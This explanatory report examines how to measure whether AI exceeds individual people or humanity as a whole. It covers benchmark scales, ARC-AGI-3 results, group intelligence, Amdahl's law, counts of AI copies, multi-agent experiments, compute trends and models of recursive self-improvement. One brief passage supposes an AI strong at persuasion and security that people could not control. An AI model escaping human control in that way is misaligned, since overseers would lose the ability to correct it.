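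AI models' abilities are correlated too, which is why the ECI can fit most benchmark results with one number per model. But some of that correlation exists because newer models are better at nearly everything, so comparing models of similar age is a stricter test. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found in *On the Measure of a Model* that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not reliably give the answers people preferred or do best on practical tasks.

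GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two leading models of November 2026, roughly tie on the ECI. Astra is 5.5 percentage points ahead on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable is 10.9 points ahead on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard rules. Which model is smarter depends on the test, but almost any sensible set of tests would rank both above a model from 2023.

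A single scale works worst when it covers both people and machines. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found this before it replaced its single scale with four. Its human data are thin, but the result is what the fourth premise predicts. The scale that fits people can differ from the one that fits AI models.

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's average performance across many tasks. Calculating that average requires assigning each task a probability, so someone still has to decide how much each one counts. They also recommend recording how success falls as tasks get harder. Two models with the same average can be very different if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

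### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) explain in *Pathways to AGI* that he objects to ordinary benchmarks because a developer can get a high score with enough training data or by optimising for one task, and the score then shows little about how the system would handle something new. On this view, a chess engine shows almost no intelligence, however well it plays.

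Chollet devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test this idea, first with picture puzzles and then, in ARC-AGI-3, with unfamiliar game worlds. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule for each level:

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

Here a is the number of actions the AI takes to solve the level, and h, the human standard, is the number the second-best of ten first-time players took. If that player needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 100 scores 1%, and one that needs 12 scores 69%.

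Scores have risen extraordinarily fast. Under the standard rules, the same software runs every company's model. Providers can also use their own general settings, which let a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next:

| Model | Results from 2026 | Standard rules | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | March | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
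| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In March, an experiment showed what Chollet means by buying a score. Using software that people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The later results came from settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark. Chollet accepts such settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By his standard, then, the best models now learn these games about as efficiently as capable people do. The winning competition entry on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles, scored 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will require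 inventing new ideas.

Learning efficiency is closer to what many people mean by intelligence than a list of skills is, but it doesn't provide a single scale either. Efficiency is always relative to some resource. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions and ignores how long the model reasons between them, and testing GPT-6 Astra under the standard rules cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Measuring learning per dollar, or per page of earlier training, might rank people and machines quite differently. Any such measure also requires choosing which skills the system should learn, so the problem of weighting skills remains. And because ARC-AGI-3 caps the score for each level at 1, a machine that learned 10,000 times as efficiently as a person would get the same score as one that only matched a person.

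### What survives without a single line

If the argument against a single line succeeds, some comparisons are still possible. These invented scores out of 100 are for a person, a savant machine and an all-round machine:

| | Person | Savant | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Planning | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| Reading people | 80 | 30 | 85 |
| **Average, equal weights** | 57 | 58 | 72 |
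| **Average, 60% mathematics, 20% each for the others** | 46 | 71 | 67 |
| **Average, 60% reading people, 20% each for the others** | 66 | 47 | 77 |

The savant ranks far above the person if mathematics counts most, and far below if reading people does. Which of the savant and the all-rounder ranks higher also depends on the weights. But the all-rounder ranks above the person under any weights, because it is better at all three tasks. Its lead in any weighted average is between its smallest lead on a single task, 5 points, and its largest, 30.

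Multiples work in the same way if each task has a ratio scale. If these scores are treated as ratios, the all-rounder is 2 times as good as the person at mathematics but only 1.06 times as good at reading people, so the overall multiple can be anything between those two, depending on the weights. The smallest multiple is the most that can be claimed whatever the weights. If a machine could do every task on a list in a thousandth of the time people need or less, it would be at least a thousand times as fast at any mixture of those tasks. A claim that AI will be 10,000 times smarter could be made precise in this way, but AI would have to be at least 10,000 times better even at the task where its lead was smallest.

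The list still has to exclude some tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can match another in every computable environment and beat it in some. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes anything else. Being better "at everything" therefore has to mean being better at everything on a list of tasks people care about, such as the "virtually all domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Drawing up that list takes judgement, but far less than deciding how much each task counts.

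Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any machine will pass even this test, because they expect people to remain better at some things as long as brains and AI have different designs. How much such exceptions matter depends on why one is asking. An AI that was better than people at research, planning, persuasion and computer security but worse at folding laundry would fail a strict version of the test, though people might still be unable to control it.

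## What it would take to exceed humanity as a whole

The best-known version of Reading C, which compares AI with humanity acting together, is in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a machine that reaches three levels as it keeps improving. It first matches one person, later matches "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity", and finally reaches "strong superintelligence", where it is vastly more capable than all of present-day humanity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the passage as an example of ranking all minds on a single scale, which they reject. But the levels still make sense if we compare the machine with people task by task.

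Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would fit nine centuries of thinking into eight hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better. It might do things that no number of people could, just as no number of chimpanzees could have discovered calculus.

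### Why individual scores don't add up

IQs can't be meaningfully added because the scale has no true zero, so humanity's total of 820 billion would mean nothing. A sum would also give the wrong idea of what groups can do. A thousand people can stuff a thousand times as many envelopes as one person, but they do only about as well on a hard puzzle as their best member, since only one of them needs to solve it. If IQ follows a bell curve, making a group a thousand times larger raises its highest IQ by only about 20 points. On average, the highest IQ would be about 123 among ten people, 149 among a thousand, 173 among a million and 195 among everyone alive.

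Humanity can do more than the most capable person can, because people specialise and build on one another's work. How much more depends on the task and on how well people work together.

### How well small groups perform

Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, asked whether groups have a general factor like the *g* found in individuals. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave them puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, which they called *c*, explained 43% of the variation. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* notes that *g* typically explains 30 to 50% of the variation among individuals.

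The factor, *c*, also predicted how well groups did on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 when they played draughts against a computer and 0.28 when they designed a building, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. Its correlation with the members' average intelligence was only about 0.15. Groups scored higher if their members took roughly equal turns at speaking and were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

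Later work disputes how much *c* adds to individual intelligence. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks. *c* therefore explained about 7% of the variation in performance, and most of the studies had not controlled for the members' own IQs. *High-performing teams* (Bates and Gupta) found that the members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. If that is right, *c* mostly reflects the members' individual intelligence. The photograph test is also weak, because many people score close to its maximum.

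The original study therefore probably overstated how much a group's ability differs from that of its members. Even if it didn't, *c* only ranks small groups against each other, so it doesn't measure how much more 5,000 people can do than five.

### The World plays chess

Two online games tested much larger groups. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began a game against "the World" on a Microsoft website. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Four young experts recommended moves, and other players shared their analysis on a message board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

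In April 2025 more than 143,000 people began a game on Chess.com against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. They again voted on each move, with 24 hours for each vote. The game used Freestyle rules, which shuffle the pieces behind the pawns at the start so that players can't rely on memorised openings. It ended in a draw after 32 moves, when the crowd checked Carlsen's king and the same position occurred for the third time.

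A typical voter would have lost quickly to either champion, so both crowds played far above the level of their average member. They had time to find good analysis and often followed their strongest players. In 1999 many voters relied on Irina Krush, who was 15. Late in the game the website failed to post one of her recommendations in time. The voters chose a different move, and Kasparov soon won.

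The better result in 2025 doesn't show that a crowd gets stronger as it grows, because the rules and the opponent were different. Some voters may also have consulted chess engines. Chess.com bans this but can't easily detect it in so large a crowd.

Today a chess engine on a phone would beat either crowd if the voters had no engines of their own, so machines have already exceeded humanity as a whole on this one task. A larger crowd can examine more possible moves, but nobody in it can be sure what position they will face ten moves later.

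### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, describes how much time extra workers can save. He was thinking of computer processors, but the arithmetic is the same for people. If workers can share a fraction p of a job, n workers will finish it faster than one by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose developing a vaccine would take one person 100 years. Others could share 95 of those years of work, but the remaining five are steps that each depend on the result of the one before. A hundred people would need 5 years for those steps and 0.95 years for the rest, so they would finish in 5.95 years, about 17 times as fast as one person. Everyone alive working together would still need 5 years, so they would be only 20 times as fast as one person.

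The table shows how many times faster a group would be for three kinds of job:

| People | Half the work divides | 95% divides | 99.9% divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 17 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 20 | 909 |
| 8.2 billion | 2.0 | 20 | 1,000 |

A machine with the abilities of one person but 21 times the speed would therefore finish the vaccine sooner than all of humanity, because it would also speed up the steps that people can't share. This is the advantage of Bostrom's speed superintelligence. The machine would lose this advantage if those five years were spent waiting to see whether vaccinated people fall ill, since faster thinking doesn't make an infection develop sooner.

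Amdahl's law leaves out the effort of coordinating, which makes large groups look better than they are. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 10,000 people form about 50 million. The law also assumes that one person could eventually do the whole job. That leaves out specialisation, which makes large groups look worse than they are.

Another problem is that researchers may work on the same idea without knowing it, which Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call "stepping on toes" in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). New ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. Allowing for both problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century's worth of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade.

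### DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete threshold for exceeding humanity. They use "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It must do this on virtually all tasks people care about, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 30,000 experts, the machine would have one year to beat 300,000 years of human work.

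The experts have only the technology and knowledge that were available in 2010. Without a rule like this, no machine could ever exceed humanity, because people could build an equally good machine and let it do the work. Each improvement in AI would also raise the standard that AI has to meet, since a mathematician with an AI assistant can do more in 2026 than the same mathematician could in 2010. Bostrom avoided this problem similarly, by fixing his standard for one person at 2014.

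Freezing the technology people are assumed to have makes the threshold definite but less relevant to safety. People trying to stop a dangerous AI in 2040 would have the tools of 2040, which might include other AI systems. A machine could beat DeepMind's experts and still lose to people using AI.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that allows for this. Under it, a system is superintelligent once it does as well alone as with a large group of people helping. They decided against it because it could be much harder to meet and might suggest that people would become obsolete, although someone would still have to decide what the machine's work was for.

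Tens of thousands of experts are a tiny part of humanity, so DeepMind's threshold is much lower than Bostrom's second level for work that everyone could share, such as inspecting all the world's buildings. The difference is smaller for a single research problem, because few such problems could keep millions of people usefully busy.

No one can run this test directly, because it would require hiring 30,000 experts and denying them everything invented since 2010. The historical record offers a rough substitute. Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve the two optimisation problems that OpenAI's AI solved in November 2026. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes. Thousands of programmers have worked on that code since 1991.

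AI has therefore already succeeded at some tasks in mathematics and computing where large, loosely organised groups of people had not. But most of those people were not working on them full time, and the threshold also covers almost every other field.

### A test against teams of experts

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a test that someone could run. It ranks AI systems by how much they can do without people, as the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. To reach the top level, a system must beat teams of experts in every family of tasks, under the same conditions and price limits. It must also meet other requirements, including improving itself and working cheaply.

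For each family of tasks, the test calculates

m = (q_AI − q_experts) / σ

Here q_AI and q_experts are the average quality of each side's work, scored from 0 to 1, and σ is the margin of error in the difference between them. The system passes if m is at least about 2, because a lead that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose an AI leads by an average of 0.06 over 25 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across tasks. The margin of error is 0.1/√25, or 0.02, so m is 3 and the AI passes. With 2,500 tasks, the margin of error would fall to 0.002, and a lead of 0.004 would be enough to pass. The test therefore measures how sure we can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is.

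Chojecki doesn't specify the size of the human team either, and beating five experts is much easier than beating a research field. The human results are also fixed only for a limited testing period, so the standard could rise as people get better tools. DeepMind's threshold is closer to Reading C, but a laboratory could run Chojecki's test next year.

### How many copies could run

A company that has one AI worker can have as many as its chips will run. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated the number for OpenAI's GPT-5, counting only tasks that the model could already do:

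1. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. From this and from ChatGPT's usage, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day.
2. People think at about 380 words a minute, which makes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If one of GPT-5's tokens is worth one of theirs, OpenAI could run 80 million workers.
3. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. By that measure OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million.

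Combining the two methods gave about 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain, as Reading A does, gives only about 100,000. Estimates of how many people a set of chips can replace depend heavily on the method, even for the same model.

Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. If companies used all the world's AI chips as OpenAI used its own, the December 2026 stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents could run around 320 million copies of GPT-5, equal to 4% of the world's population. With the same margin of error, the range is 18 million to 14 billion copies, so we can't rule out that the world can already run more copies than there are people.

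MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold. They give the example of 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts. With 25-fold annual growth, these would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers after about 17 months, and everyone alive after three and a half years. With the fivefold annual growth in Forethought's conservative scenario, they would outnumber everyone after seven years.

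These dates assume that companies use all efficiency gains to run more copies. In practice, they use much of these gains to run better models, which would mean fewer but more capable copies.

Many copies of the first human-level AI could be running almost as soon as it is trained, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. A comment on *Counting AGIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky's 2022 estimate that the computing power used to create such a system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

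### What copies can do that people can't

Eight billion copies of an AI would have advantages over eight billion people. A new surgeon or engineer spends years learning what others already know. A company can train one AI specialist and then copy it thousands of times, including everything it has learned. It can also pause the copies when there is no work and restart them later without loss.

Copies can also share memory. If one learns from a failed experiment, the others can train on its full record, whereas people rely on a conversation or a written report. Copies of the same model can even combine the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. But Genewein and colleagues point out that watching someone else's decisions doesn't always provide enough information to learn how to make them.

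Copying also has a disadvantage, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may agree on a wrong answer. Human groups benefit from members who know different things and think in different ways. Developers can give the copies different instructions or further training, but it is not yet known how far this can replace human variety.

### Whether many agents outperform one

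*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse. This is roughly what we would expect from Amdahl's law once the overhead of coordination is included.

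Adding agents also tended to lower the results when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. But the researchers' statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results, so these patterns are only tendencies.

Adding more agents can eventually make a team worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked and then fell sharply as teams grew, while performance on tasks that depend on knowledge held up better in larger teams. A single agent may also be able to achieve some of what teams do. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills could come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens.

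*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent and most useful experiment for judging large populations of agents. The researchers gave agents 12 hours each on 12 difficult tasks, including formal proofs and finding ways to attack a web browser. Software scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. A group of 100 agents could work separately, in ten teams of ten or as one team of 100. On all four tasks where the researchers tried both team sizes, the ten teams of ten scored 8 to 30% higher than the team of 100, and the single large team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64.

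A short calculation shows why. If results follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts will on average score

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, a lone agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. A team of ten averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Small teams raise the average, and running several gives more chances of an unusually good result. One large team has only a single chance.

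By the same calculation, going from 100 independent attempts to 8.2 billion would raise a(N) only from 2.5 to about 6.4. Billions of copies working separately on the same problem would therefore do better than a hundred, but not nearly in proportion to their number.

Agents could produce more by working together, but they have some of the same difficulties as people. Wang and colleagues found that agents in a team agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. The agents also copied one another's best solutions, which helped small teams but tended to make large ones settle on a single approach too early. An earlier system connected more than a thousand agents, but its performance levelled off as the number grew.

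These results warrant some caution because the researchers ran each of the larger teams only one to five times per task and used a fairly small model. Their method also needs a reliable way to pick the best attempt, which exists for a computer program but often not for a business plan or a peace treaty.

It is still unclear whether managers help groups of AI agents. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a large AI company might not need the layers of management that slow human companies down. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of nine others, results got worse because the workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it. But Kim and colleagues found that a coordinator helped with financial analysis and caught many errors. The manager in Wang's study may have had less to contribute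 because the tasks were scored automatically.

These experiments used at most about a thousand agents, while companies already organise tens of thousands of people. Better organisation may let AI teams grow much larger. With the methods tested so far, running more copies helps far more with work that can be divided than with a single hard problem. To exceed humanity on that kind of problem, a machine would mainly have to think faster or better.

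## Whether more computing power will bring that much more ability by 2050

Companies will almost certainly have far more computing power in 2050 than today, but on the hardest problems this helps only if it makes machines think faster or better. The case that it will has three premises: effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms) will keep growing, ability will rise with it, and AI will speed up AI research, making progress faster still. Researchers have good data on the growth of effective compute, but they disagree about how much it increases ability and how far AI can accelerate its own development.

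### How fast effective compute grows

Effective compute grows when chips get cheaper, when companies buy more of them, and when researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. An algorithm that needs a third of the operations lets each chip do the work of three. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, hardware improvements multiply effective compute by about 1.5, investment by about 2.5, and better algorithms by about 3. Multiplied together, these factors give 11.25, which they round down to 10.

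This is how many times today's effective compute there would be if all three trends continued, if investment stopped growing, or if only hardware improved:

| Time from now | All three (10× a year) | Flat investment (4×) | Hardware only (1.5×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 years | 100,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 10 years | 10 billion | 1 million | 58 |
| 24 years (2050) | 10^24 | 3 × 10^14 | 17,000 |

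The tenfold rate can't last long in an economy like today's, because AI spending that grew 2.5-fold a year would equal most of the world's present output by 2031. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace might continue without major obstacles until the end of this decade, which would bring a gain of about a thousandfold. After that, growth in investment has to slow unless AI has made the world much richer.

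If investment stays flat, the other two factors still give about fourfold growth a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This calculation holds ability constant, so it shows that today's AI will become very cheap and that companies can run many more copies of it. It does not show that any copy will be better at thinking.

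The factor for algorithms is harder to estimate than the other two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the computing needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates as high as 6. Cunningham and colleagues also note that better algorithms have historically depended on more computing power. If that remains true, flat investment would slow progress in algorithms too, and even fourfold growth would be optimistic.

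The definition is also circular. To say that one algorithm is three times as efficient as another, someone has to judge that the models they produce are equally capable, which requires a measure of ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledges this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and calls the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

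### What a tenfold increase buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a simple rule for how language models improve. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls as a power of the computing used to train it:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the computing power and C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A loss of 2 would fall to 1.78, then 1.59, then 1.42, with each drop smaller than the last. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power.

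Those are poor returns in predicting text, but few people want an AI for that skill. On long tasks, a modest drop in the error rate can make a large difference. A model with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If its error rate halves, it has an even chance of finishing one of 138 steps.

Ability on benchmarks has risen much faster than one would expect from the loss alone. The ECI gains about 14 points a year, so if effective compute grows tenfold a year, each tenfold increase adds 14 points. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that further tenfold increases will each add the same number. But METR's time horizon also grows about tenfold a year, and the project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Someone who predicts a billionfold gain in intelligence from a billionfold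 gain in effective compute is therefore assuming, without saying so, that intelligence should be measured on a scale like time horizon or revenue rather than in ECI points.

If the steps on the ECI stay equal, fourfold annual growth in computing power would take the best model from 174 today to about 376 in 2050, compared with 510 if all three trends continued. Hardware alone would take it to about 233. That gain of 59 points is more than the 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2, so AI could improve a great deal by 2050 even without more investment or better algorithms.

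The two larger forecasts extrapolate much further beyond the evidence than the smallest one does. Kaplan's trends covered about seven tenfold increases, whereas the three forecasts for 2050 assume 24, 14 and 4 more. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have been accurate over limited ranges, but that simple ones sometimes fail.

Training data could run short before computing power does. To get the best model from a given amount of computing, developers need data roughly in proportion to the square root of that amount, so if the computing used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the data must double each year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If that amount doubled every year, it would pass 300 trillion in 2028, roughly Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of all the usable public text people have written.

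Genewein and colleagues reply that models can produce their own data by practising in simulations and in the real world. This works best where software can check the result, as it can with programs and formal proofs. It is much less clear how a model would practise negotiating a treaty, since nobody can run the same negotiation a million times and score it. If human data runs short, AI may therefore improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" abilities, such as optimising AI code, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs.

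### Good's argument and the growth equation

The largest predictions depend on AI improving itself. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

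Modern versions rely on copying as well. Tom Davidson of Forethought, interviewed in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thinks that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest advances in AI. A company with an AI as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Davidson thinks a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year is possible, while research based on interviews with AI researchers suggested that progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast.

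Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A simple growth equation shows what else he needed:

dA/dt = k × A^ε

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms and dA/dt is how fast it improves. The constant k stands for everything outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers. The exponent ε is the strength of the feedback. If A rises by 1%, new improvements arrive ε% faster. Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year:

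| ε | Time for each successive doubling, in years | A after 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8, … | 120 times |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 17 million times |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.35, … | Infinite after 3.4 years |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last row only means that the equation must stop holding within 3.4 years. When ε is below 1, AI still helps with the research, but growth slows unless people add more researchers or chips.

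Cunningham and colleagues divide ε into the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones and a loop through AI, in which better algorithms make better AI, which then finds more algorithms. If the direct effect were 0.4, for example, the loop would have to contribute more than 0.6 for progress to accelerate by itself.

In most industries the direct effect is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The best-known evidence is a 2020 finding by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The chip industry kept up its pace only by hiring more researchers.

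The usual reply is that AI can supply the extra researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when this would be enough. More efficient AI lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, which has the same effect as population growth in ordinary economic models. Progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the supply of automated labour. More capable AI that is no cheaper to run raises the limit on what research can achieve but adds no researchers, so it can't sustain the acceleration. Tasks that AI can't do also take up a growing share of the cost of research, until they determine its pace.

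Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From what companies report about how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual gain is about 9%. At 14 points a year, AI would have to multiply research productivity about sevenfold every year, but it currently multiplies it a little over threefold. They say the gain per point has been rising and could reach the 15% threshold in the near future.

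In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is. It is hard to tell whether his estimate or Cunningham's is closer, because the data on how much AI helps are so poor. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic staff gave an average estimate of 4 times. METR thought its figure was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, while Anthropic's staff probably overestimated the effect.

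The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't given enough evidence for it. He cites the growing difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits on hardware, and fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains. Whether those gains are slow depends on the scale, though, since a steady rise in a chess program's Elo rating is an exponential rise in its odds of winning.

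Thorstad makes a strong case against long-lasting acceleration, but even a short acceleration could matter. If ε were 1.5 for just three years in the example above, A would grow 68-fold instead of 8-fold.

### How much AI research AI does now

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

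Having AI do a quarter of the research work is still far from a self-sustaining feedback loop. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the true speed-up could be larger.

The share also depends on what one counts. Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Both accounts may be right, because a project involves many small decisions and few key ideas.

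OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. It also reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

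The effect on the pace of progress seems much smaller so far. iXBT reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures over a longer period. That is an acceleration of 17%, whereas METR estimated 90% for Anthropic. The gap between the two companies may be partly due to their different versions of the index.

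*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot study from November, reports a controlled experiment that doesn't rely on the companies' own estimates. METR randomly assigned researchers either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The newer model brought a large gain, but on a single task with a clear score.

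Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately in October. The tested model proposed experiments, and a second model, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If that attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

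Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. If this also holds inside AI companies, better judgement could let them get much more out of scarce computing power.

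The quality of the final result, however, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions by how new they were. None contained a component that was missing from the published literature, but neither did any of the human experts' solutions, which weakens this as evidence against the models. The tasks gave quick, reliable scores, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

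Adding TasteVal's result to Cunningham's model can produce self-sustaining acceleration, but only if AI runs all the experiments and companies spend nothing on human researchers. If a third of spending still goes to people, acceleration requires more favourable assumptions, and it does not occur at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

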